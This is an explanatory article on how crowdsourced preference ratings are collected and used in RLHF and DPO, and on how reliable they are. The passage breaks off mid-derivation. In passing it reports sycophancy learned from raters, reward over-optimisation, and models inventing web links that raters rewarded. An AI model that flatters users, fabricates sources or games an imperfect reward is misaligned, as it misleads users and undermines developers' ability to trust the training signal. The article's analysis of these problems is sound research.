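# The quality of crowdsourced human preference ratings as training data for language models

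## How preference ratings are collected and turned into training

A preference rating is a person's judgement that one answer from a language model is better than another, or a single mark of approval or disapproval such as a thumbs-up. Companies that build chatbots collect large numbers of these ratings and train on them. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people will probably prefer. Much of the rating is done by crowd raters, who are paid crowdworkers, volunteers and ordinary users not chosen for their knowledge of the subject. People have disputed the quality of their ratings as training data for as long as RLHF has been in use.

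RLHF comes late in a model's training. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A pretrained model continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method by Lambert (2026), gives the example of a pretrained Llama model from Meta that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then rambled about faith-based charities, internet gambling and the calendar. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped. This further training, called post-training, usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. Developers use preference ratings after that.

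### One rating, step by step

Suppose someone asks a model why the sky is blue. The developer has the model write two answers, A and B. A rater reads both and picks A.

Raters often also say how strongly they prefer an answer, but most of that information is not used in training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how the AI company Anthropic gave its raters a graded scale running from one answer to the other. The researchers dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Whether a rater found A somewhat better or far better, the training data therefore recorded only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The rater's reasons are not used in training either. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, since the chosen one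 only has to be better than the alternative shown.

A rater can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI asked raters to rank four to nine answers per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but these are far from independent because they all come from the same ranking. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into the dataset as though they were independent, the model trained on them overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

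The next step is to train a reward model on the pairs. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and gives back one number, the score r. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a larger gap means a more lopsided expected vote. Only the gap matters. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

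loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If 100 raters compare A with B and 70 choose A, the formula matches the vote when σ of the gap is 0.7, which means a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same gap minimizes the average loss over the 100 votes. The loss is 0.693 if the reward model scores the answers equally, 0.611 at a gap of 0.85, and 0.727 at a gap of 2, which would predict that 88% choose A. The 30 votes for B hold A's score down because they add more loss as the gap widens.

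The calculation is the same whatever reason the 70 people had for choosing A. They may have spotted a mistake in B or liked A's tone. A crowd split between firm, opposing tastes produces the same 0.85 as a crowd that is mostly guessing with a slight lean towards A.

Real pairs seldom get 100 votes. Anthropic's raters judged replies to messages they had written themselves, so a pair normally had one vote, and the reward model had to estimate the likely split from single votes on many similar answers. Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual choices on comparisons not used in training. On average, the predictions of a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ratings was slightly underconfident. The close fit holds for answers like those in the training data, but the scores became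 unreliable when the researchers trained a language model to achieve much higher ones.

### From a score to a changed model

With a reward model in hand, the developer no longer needs a person for each judgement. The language model receives fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, none with human labels) and writes answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats many times. The danger is over-optimisation: training so hard against an imperfect score that the score rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and maximise

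r(answer) − β · log[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation, which dates from May 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Lambert sets out the derivation. For any given scores, the best possible model under the penalised objective has a known form: its probability for an answer is proportional to π_ref(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β). Solving that for r gives β · log[π(answer)/π_ref(answer)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between scores, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

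−log σ(β · log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

The developer can lower this loss directly on the stored pairs by raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. This takes less compute and is much simpler to run. But it relies on the same votes and the same Bradley–Terry assumption as before, so faults in the ratings can enter training in the same way.

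For the 70–30 vote, the formula for the best possible model multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A over B by e^(0.85/β). With β at 1, that factor is 7/3, the same as the odds among the raters. With β at 0.1, it is (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but it can still turn a moderate majority among raters into near-certainty in the model, even if the majority was wrong.

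### Who gives the ratings

Paid crowdworkers produced Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, one of the best-known public preference datasets. Anthropic hired them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays per task, and Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. It aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage. Workers chatted with a model about anything they wanted help with and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. It chose whom to keep by spot-checking their writing, guessing that people who wrote interesting conversations would also judge replies well, and did not filter workers by how often their choices matched anyone else's. They produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.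 Bai and colleagues report that Mechanical Turk workers made up about half of the regular team but produced 80–85% of a typical week's comparisons, partly because payment per task encouraged quicker conversations.

Crowdworkers can also rate answers on a scale instead of choosing between two. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries £9 an hour to rate up to four answers each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider position became a score from 1 to 100, which the raters never saw. Scores show how strongly someone feels, and researchers can later convert them into rankings, but not the reverse. Scores are also noisier, because placing a slider takes more thought than picking the better answer and two people may use the scale differently.

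Trained contractors work under closer supervision. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, gave them a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and the ability to identify harmful text, but not for knowledge of medicine or law, so they were well-trained crowd raters rather than expert raters. Expert raters are chosen for their knowledge of the field an answer covers. They are scarcer, and Lambert reports that buyers must book work in mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

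Volunteers contribute to a shared project without pay. The main example is OpenAssistant, which asked the public to write messages and rank replies for an open chatbot and drew 13,500 contributors.

The last group is the users of a live product. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every reply. These reactions are called user signals. Users get only the product in return and have no obligation to rate carefully. Some companies train on these choices directly, while others only use them to compare versions.

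The largest public collection of user votes comes from Arena, a site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which rewards users with free access to leading models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting process. A visitor accepts terms that allow the site to publish the data, then types any prompt. Two models answer side by side, with their names hidden until after the vote. The visitor votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one seems better. The site filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker, since these could reveal which models are answering. It pairs models of similar strength more often, because an extra vote on such a pair provides more information.

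Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry formula with one score for each model, whereas a reward model scores each answer. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. The total had passed two million by that October, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024). The site screened for bots and capped daily votes from each internet address, but these filters did little to separate careful voters from careless ones. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert puts Arena's annualized revenue in 2026 at about $100 million.

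### Two meanings of quality

The quality of ratings can mean either their reliability or their validity. Ratings are reliable if the same rater, or a different one, would give the same rating again. Researchers usually measure reliability by the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same answer. Ratings are valid if they reflect what the developer wants, such as answers that are true and useful.

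Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. If every rater prefers a longer but false answer, agreement is perfect, but the data trains the model to prefer it too. Suppose that B was the correct answer in the example above. Raising the number of raters from 100 to 10,000 would make the estimated gap of 0.85 more precise, but the ratings would still favour A. More ratings reduce random error, meaning mistakes that favour neither kind of answer, but not systematic bias, meaning mistakes that favour the same kind.

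InstructGPT shows how even attentive raters can produce ratings that don't measure what researchers want. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could guess wrong. The contractors also put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers said they really cared about the evaluation priorities, so the training ratings were only a proxy for their goal.

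Workers in Anthropic's design did not have to guess what a prompt's writer wanted, because they rated replies to their own prompts. But the design may have encouraged sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, because the person rating an answer was also the person it could flatter. Lambert describes an open question, inspired by the RLHF researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers.

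Anthropic also told its workers never to reward the model for a falsehood, and warned them that it often invented web addresses. Yet Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred replies containing links that did not work, even though anyone could check a link by clicking on it. The researchers had not expected workers to do much fact-checking. A reward model that predicted these workers' choices perfectly would have given high scores to invented links, and testing it against more votes from the same workers would not have revealed the problem.

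### Where crowd ratings still enter in 2026

People were the only workable source of preference ratings when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, but developers now also use automatic rewards and AI feedback. Automatic rewards suit mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results, because a program can test whether the answer is right without a rater. Training with these rewards has grown quickly and takes a rising share of computing power. With AI feedback, a language model compares the responses, sometimes using a list of written principles or a marking scheme for the particular prompt. Lambert, whose textbook was current to late November 2026, puts the cost of one human preference rating at a dollar or more, and occasionally above ten dollars, while an AI rating costs less than a cent.

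Developers still use human ratings for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and taste. Academic experiments often find that AI ratings work about as well, particularly when the researchers test only chat. The leading companies nevertheless treat their human ratings as a competitive advantage. They do not publish their mix of human and AI ratings, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much they still rely on human ones. NVIDIA is more open than most and has used both purchased human comparisons and AI feedback to train its Nemotron models.

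Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while AI ratings have the reverse. "Low bias" can at best mean lower than that of AI ratings, because Lambert also lists sycophancy, wordiness and a preference for certain formatting among the biases that pass from preference data into models, and attributes sycophancy to the human raters in the same textbook.

Most of the preference data for the best-known models now comes from professional workforces under contract. A small contract might cost $500,000 and run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early work because of poor quality. Ratings also come from product users and from public votes, such as those on Arena, whose released data researchers have used to train and test reward models. In some recent work, an AI judge handles most comparisons and people judge the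 hard ones. Human raters then see fewer pairs, but those pairs take the most effort to judge carefully.

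## Whether raters read closely and hold a real preference

Voting on Arena takes one click, but reading both answers first takes much longer. In the Arena data that Zhao and colleagues studied, answers from three Llama and Mistral models averaged about 325 tokens, or roughly 240 words. Reading two answers of that length takes about two minutes at an ordinary speed.

When two answers disagree about a fact, the rater has to check the fact as well as read the answers. Suppose one answer claims a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the other denies it. To know which is right, the rater has to work out the two areas, about 64 and 117 square inches. Comparing code requires running both programs, preferably on inputs that might break them. For medical advice, the rater may have to look up a dose or a drug interaction.

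Raters usually lose nothing by not reading the responses closely. Arena visitors get free use of the models even if they vote carelessly. Someone who wanted a dinner recipe already has one before voting, and a careful vote would mostly benefit other people. Workers paid per task finish sooner if they skim.

### Three kinds of poor vote

Zhao and colleagues identify three kinds of poor votes. Apathetic votes come from visitors who don't care and click more or less at random. Adversarial votes come from people trying to push a particular model up the leaderboard. Arbitrary votes come from people who are trying to choose well but have no clear grounds for preferring either answer.

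To measure the effect of apathy, the researchers took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random votes. They tracked three models. Randomising 10% of the votes moved Llama-2-13b-chat up from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct down from 36th to 41st, and left Llama-2-7b-chat at 21st.

These changes in rank look like luck. Llama-2-13b-chat dropped two places when 5% of the votes were random, then gained five at 10%. Random votes favour no model, but they pull every matchup towards an even split, and models with nearly equal scores then swap places by chance. The three models also appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so their ranks depended on relatively few votes. A five-place change matters to a company that advertises its rank, but it may reflect a very small change in score. The 10% is also only an assumption, because Zhao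 and colleagues knew of no study of how ordinary Arena visitors behave and so could not estimate the real share of apathetic votes.

An adversarial voter has to recognise the target model while its name is hidden. A developer can do this with its own model, because it can compute how likely that model was to write each token of an answer. If nearly all the tokens are among the model's likeliest choices, the answer probably came from that model. Zhao and colleagues used a version of this test that correctly identified at least 91% of each model's answers and wrongly attributed 10–13% of other answers to that model. When they simulated an attacker who controlled 10% of the votes, Mistral-7b-instruct climbed from 36th to 29th and Llama-2-7b-chat from 21st to 17th.

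In October 2024 the researchers also tested the live Arena site with a program that sent 100 prompts, got past the bot checks and voted. It voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the rankings. A fifth of the answers it received came from the yi-lightning models, which launched two days later. The researchers inferred that Arena was showing these models more often to collect enough votes on them. A dishonest developer could exploit that practice, because its new model would appear often while its rank was being settled.

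To study arbitrary votes, the researchers recruited four computer science undergraduates with a strong interest in language technology. The students rated answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, on separate criteria that included reasoning and writing style. They had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. Even so, their agreement was little better than chance, ranging from −12 to 27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. Four students are a small sample, but they had the time and motivation that Arena voters may lack. Zhao and colleagues don't regard arbitrary votes as worthless, because an even split is the correct result when two models answer a question equally well.

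In the dataset, a careless vote looks the same as an honest vote on a close question, because each is just a prompt, two answers and a choice that other people might not have made. Removing raters who often disagree with others would therefore also remove careful people who rate open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing whole rankings instead. Careful voters may disagree about single answers, but over many votes they should rank the models in much the same order. This method requires many votes per person, and few Arena visitors cast enough. Adversarial voters can also hide by asking open-ended questions, where either choice looks reasonable, and by changing internet addresses to avoid Arena's check for unusual voting patterns.

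### An audit of 500 Arena votes

Surge AI, which sells expert work on training data, thinks the problem is much worse than 10%. In a post that circulated in January 2026, it described Arena voters as random internet users who skim for two seconds and click on their favourite. Surge examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In its cake pan example, the voter chose the answer that called the pans equal in size. In another, the voter preferred an answer that misplaced a line of Dorothy's in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge blames voters' taste for length, formatting and confidence.

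Surge gains business if AI companies stop trusting free ratings. Its figure could still be right, but this incentive makes the method important, and Surge has not published the method. Surge does not explain how it picked the 500 votes, who judged them again, whether those judges knew the original choice, or how it counted ties. Its heading for the result, "52% Wrong", treats every disagreement as the voter's mistake.

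Surge gives no timing data to support its claim that most Arena visitors vote within two seconds, though some probably do. Two seconds is enough time to read about eight words. One Arena user said in the Hacker News discussion of Surge's post (*LMArena is a cancer on AI*, submitted by jumploops) that they asked about niche subjects they knew well, so that mistakes were easy to spot. Another commenter replied that there was no reason to think such a user was typical. The first user's account shows that voters sometimes check facts without looking anything up, but one person's habits can't establish how most people vote.

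Two people choosing between A and B by flipping coins would disagree half the time. Surge's judges disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes, and the sampling error on that many votes is about four percentage points either way. If Surge counted only votes for A or B, its judges and Arena's voters agreed about as often as coin flips would.

Disagreement elsewhere is lower. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 63% agreement in Anthropic's rating work, or disagreement on 37% of comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) covers two datasets in which several people rated each pair of answers, and reports clear disagreement on about 39% of the pairs. That figure is not directly comparable with Surge's, because one dissenter in a group is enough for a pair to count. If three to five people choose between two answers without ties, at most two thirds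 of the pairings of raters can conflict, so two raters picked at random would clearly disagree on at most 26% of the pairs of answers. Slight disagreements, which the 39% leaves out, would add to that.

Surge's figure is therefore at least 15 points above the Anthropic one. Careless voting could explain the difference. Surge may also have picked votes that looked suspicious, or counted a tie as a disagreement whenever its own judges had a favourite. Its judges may also have been answering a different question from the voters. A commenter in the thread pointed out that Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs, so a visitor who wanted entertainment could honestly vote for an inaccurate answer. The audit is a good reason to study Arena's votes properly, but its 52% figure can't be used to estimate how many are wrong.

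### Whether payment buys attention

Buyers can pay raters instead of relying on careless volunteers, but payment per task rewards speed. A rater who works out the area of the cake pans earns less per hour than one who guesses. In the thread that jumploops started, one commenter objected that paid raters will try to maximise the payout, whatever the quality. Another expected any competent buyer to check quality as well. Checks with known answers can catch people who are barely trying, but buyers collect preference ratings largely for questions that have no recorded right answer.

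Anthropic paid its workers but still had to ban a few for what Bai and colleagues called "very poor quality data". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes their reason for not filtering more strictly. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give about as good a return on investment as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. This doesn't work if most workers fail to check the same thing.

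*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that preference data from professional assessors often contains ambiguous choices and sometimes plain errors. The researchers trained a model on preference data, including their own, and used it to look for choices that its scores strongly contradicted. A buyer can use this method to find choices to check by hand, but the model's disagreement does not prove that a rater was wrong, since the model may have learned from other raters' mistakes.

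Neither example compares paid and unpaid people on the same answers. Lambert lists how paid raters compare with volunteers among the open questions about preference data. He also asks whether repetitive rating changes a person's preferences, and whether professionals follow their instructions or their own values. Paid and unpaid raters differ in more than pay, since a volunteer may choose a subject out of interest and stop when bored, while a contractor may have to keep rating whatever they are assigned.

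Paid raters can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. This is most tempting for long answers and code, which take the most time to check honestly. The recorded choice doesn't show whether the rater or a chatbot made the judgement. The buyer would then be paying the price of a human rating for a much cheaper AI rating. If many raters used the same chatbot, they would also share its biases, and their agreement would make the data look more reliable than it was.

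The start-up Yupp tried to build a business on paying ordinary users for feedback on AI models. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), users spent credits to use the models and earned them back by giving feedback, with more credits for better feedback. They could exchange the credits for cryptocurrency or ordinary money. In *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a Tom's Guide tester put the return at roughly $1–5 an hour and described scratch cards and bonuses for keeping up a streak of regular use. Yupp may have rewarded good feedback, but it also rewarded users just for returning to the site.

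Yupp announced its closure on March 31, 2026, less than a year after its public launch. It had attracted 1.3 million users and raised $33 million. Failory's *paid to use ai* attributes the failure partly to a move from chatbots to agents that carry out tasks, which made side-by-side answers less central. It also cites AI companies spending more of their training budgets on expert ratings. The closure is better evidence about demand than about raters' attention. Arena built a large business on unpaid votes, but neither company's fortunes can show whether payment improves or harms ratings.

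### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's raters by the hour, which removes the reward for rushing, but some raters still gave very different scores to the same answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that inattention only partly explains this, because sometimes the rater has no preference to report and wouldn't form one by reading more closely.

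In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political survey questions at different times often gave only weakly related answers. Many seemed to have no real opinion, but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Rating tasks encourage non-attitudes because a rater with no view on a polite greeting is still expected to score it.

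Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from three other types of response. In each example below, taken from PRISM, the same person scored the same answer more than once. The last column shows how the researchers classified 44 such cases.

| Type of response | What produces it | Example and scores out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
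| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, in this case one that is still unsettled | A reply agreeing that a good person can't lead an insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

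Constructed preferences can still be useful. A rater could fairly see the neutral reply about Kanye West as balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who would choose A over B in 75% of settings has a weak preference, which developers can reasonably train on. They worry about choices that depend on wording or the order of the answers, which a model should not learn to exploit. The form of the question can also matter. In classic psychology experiments, some people chose A over B but scored B higher when asked to rate both. The same person could therefore produce opposite training data with a voting button and a slider.

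To tell these responses apart, the researchers propose four tests of consistency. A buyer can ask about the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, or ask about different items that involve the same value. The score for the repeat test is simple:

consistency = repeated items given the same response / all repeated items

When raters choose between two answers, a score near 0.5 suggests guessing. On a 100-point scale, a buyer can count scores within 15 points as the same. None of the tests can detect a rater who consistently misunderstands the criterion. For example, two raters may both pass every test even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

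#### Repeated answers in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues did not build a repeat test into PRISM, but some participants scored the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated very similar material. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. That percentage overstates the problem, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers. In nearly all the others, the prompt was the same but the answer was different, so the different scores could reflect a real preference. The 44 cases in the table are stronger evidence because the prompt, answer and model were all the same, and the scores still differed by 35 points on average.

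The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to classify the cases, based partly on whether they could imagine a preference about the content. This probably helps explain why they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes.

A less worrying explanation for some of the differences is that PRISM's raters could score several answers together. A rater might score a standard greeting high next to three worse replies and low next to three better ones. The scores would then change while the rater's order of preference stayed the same, and ordinary reward-model training uses only the order.

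#### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. Developers need similar judgements when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests, although these ratings are not choices between answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three differed only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

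The averages show two different problems. For a pair of questions about security research, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average only moved from 48 to 49 because the individual changes cancelled out, as random errors do. For the reactor pair, 24% changed their score that much, and the average fell from 80 to 65. The wording pushed people in one direction, and adding more raters would not correct that. This assumes that the two reactor requests were equivalent. One researcher judged that they were, but a careful rater might have found "ignoring alarms" in the first version more reckless.

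The researchers then measured consistency across the whole dataset. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the scores within the theme / average variance in random groups of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Most raters averaged below 1, so their ratings were not simply random. But the less consistent half gave harm scores that were, on average, 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that gap, though Ghafouri and colleagues present the full 13 points as the amount by which filtering shifts the mean.

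They also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They reached each verdict by repeatedly drawing five raters and using a score of 50 as the boundary. In their detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed with the less consistent half. Some borderline verdicts would probably change with any half, and the researchers do not report results for a random one. The ratio may also penalise good judgement. If a theme contains a harmless question and a dangerous one, a careful rater might score them 5 and 95, which produces a large variance.

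Despite these doubts, the link between inconsistency and leniency was strong (a correlation of −0.65), which is a reason not to assume that unstable ratings cancel out. The researchers also could not find an easy way to screen out inconsistent raters. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, and the results showed no separate cluster of bad raters.

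Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain raters' inconsistencies, since they remain among people who pass attention checks. They calculate that repeating 5% of the items to measure inconsistency would add $250 to the $5,000 cost of a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person, which is practical with hired raters but not with occasional Arena visitors. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving their ratings less weight, would produce a better reward model.

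They also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Choosing between two actual answers can be easier than giving an opinion on an abstract question. Their doubts apply most to harm, politics, emotional support and other subjects where the criteria are open to interpretation. Answers that are almost equally good pose a similar difficulty on any subject. To illustrate how noisy such data can be, Lambert reproduces two answers with nearly the same content that ChatGPT once asked him to choose between.

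## How often raters agree, and what random error does to training

Two careful raters with clear preferences may still choose different answers. Agreement rates for chat and summaries mostly fall between 60% and 80%. These rates are hard to compare because they depend on who the raters are, how much the answers differ and whether raters can declare a tie.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement between two groups as the chance that two random members, one from each group, give the same verdict on a random question. Researchers can count ties or leave them out. Random guessing produces agreement half the time when the options are A and B, but only a third of the time when a tie is also an option, so 60% agreement is a better result with three options.

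### Measured agreement

OpenAI supervised its raters unusually closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project on summaries of Reddit posts. It paid contractors by the hour, trained them on comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often contractors agreed with each other, whereas Anthropic's 63% figure is for agreement between crowdworkers and the company's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors without giving them the screening test.

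Chiang and colleagues sampled Arena votes comparing GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker models, then had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers. The students, whom the researchers call experts, did not know which model wrote which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared two groups' ratings of 209 pairs of answers. One group was staff who had gone through several rounds of rating training, and the other was people hired from the public. The main text calls the staff "domain experts", but the appendix mentions only their education and training as raters.

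| Raters compared | What they judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors with researchers | Summaries from one model | 77% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| Researchers with each other | Summaries from one model | 73% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| Screened contractors with each other | Answers to varied prompts | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
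| Unscreened contractors with each other | Answers to varied prompts | 77.3% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Crowdworkers with researchers | Chat replies | About 63% | Bai and colleagues |
| Arena voters with experts | GPT-4-Turbo against a weaker model | 72.8–83.1% | Chiang and colleagues |
| Experts with each other | GPT-4-Turbo against a weaker model | 79.4–89.8% | Chiang and colleagues |
| Public recruits with trained staff | General knowledge, logic, maths and other questions, with a tie option | 70% | Yan and colleagues |

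When comparing summaries, OpenAI's contractors agreed with its researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for that agreement, so the result shows that a company can find and train such people but doesn't show that any crowd would do as well. The contractors' agreement with the researchers depended heavily on the difficulty of the comparison, ranging from about 65% for the weakest contractors on the closest pairs to about 85% for the best contractors on the easiest ones. Researchers who discussed comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that many of their disagreements were oversights, although discussion can also make people conform.

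InstructGPT's unscreened contractors agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did. The screening had favoured people who were sensitive to different groups' preferences, and such people don't necessarily agree with each other. Anthropic did not select workers for agreement, and Bai and colleagues called their 63% agreement rate poor compared with OpenAI's results. At one stage, about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data, so the habits of a few people could have changed that rate considerably.

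The Arena study gives good evidence that voters usually recognise a much stronger model, but little evidence that they can choose well between two close answers. Chiang and colleagues take the agreement rates as a sign of decent votes, and attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters' mistakes and missed factual errors. But GPT-4-Turbo was much better than its opponent, Llama-2-13b, which made agreement easy. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of contests, and the first expert did so in 89.4%. Two people who favoured it at those rates without reading the answers would agree 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75% of the time, if neither called a tie. Voters and the first expert agreed 72.8% of the time. The second expert agreed with voters 77.8% of the time, more than the 73% this calculation predicts.

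Ties account for most of the disagreement that Yan and colleagues found. The staff and the public recruits picked opposite winners on only 4.5% of the pairs. On the other disputed pairs, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie. The published figures imply that when both groups picked a winner, they agreed about 92% of the time.

Raters can also disagree because of what they are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when asked only about helpfulness and 66.5% when asked only about safety, but only 61.7% when asked for one verdict covering both. A single verdict requires each rater to decide how much risk to accept for a helpful answer, and raters differ on that.

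### Where non-experts keep up with experts

MultiPref, a public dataset, allows a more direct comparison between experts and crowd raters. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each of the 10,461 comparisons has two ratings from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed the ratings and found that the two experts on a comparison gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, counting ties. About half the comparisons therefore have no agreed expert verdict to check the crowd's ratings against.

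Jha avoided this problem by focusing on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these comparisons and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because comparisons where each pair agrees are probably easier.

Lack of expertise may explain only part of that 9.2%, because any two groups of people will disagree to some extent. Jha made a similar calculation for MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, and found that its creators and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons. That is about the same as the rate between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref, even though both MT-Bench groups were knowledgeable. The questions and models were different, so this does not prove that expertise made no difference.

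Neither Jha nor Chiang and colleagues break their results down by subject, but comparing studies suggests that non-experts judge about as well as experts when the item itself contains everything they need. A contractor can check a summary against the original post, and people who know the language can similarly recognise hate speech. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited online labelled TikTok material, and an expert agreed with their majority on 88.3% of all items and 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. These were category labels rather than preference ratings, and on contested topics pairs of raters agreed only 56–69% of the time.

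Non-experts do worse when they need outside knowledge. Arena voters, for example, missed factual errors. The gap between experts and non-experts is probably larger in medicine, law and advanced programming, where even looking up the answer takes training, but none of these studies measured it in those fields.

Experts do not always provide a better standard than crowd raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that experts rating answers about mental health disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. A developer who replaced crowd raters with one of these experts would train the model on that expert's school of thought.

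### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate implies how often each rater is right. Suppose that every pair has one correct choice, that ties are not an option, and that two raters each find the correct choice with probability q. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

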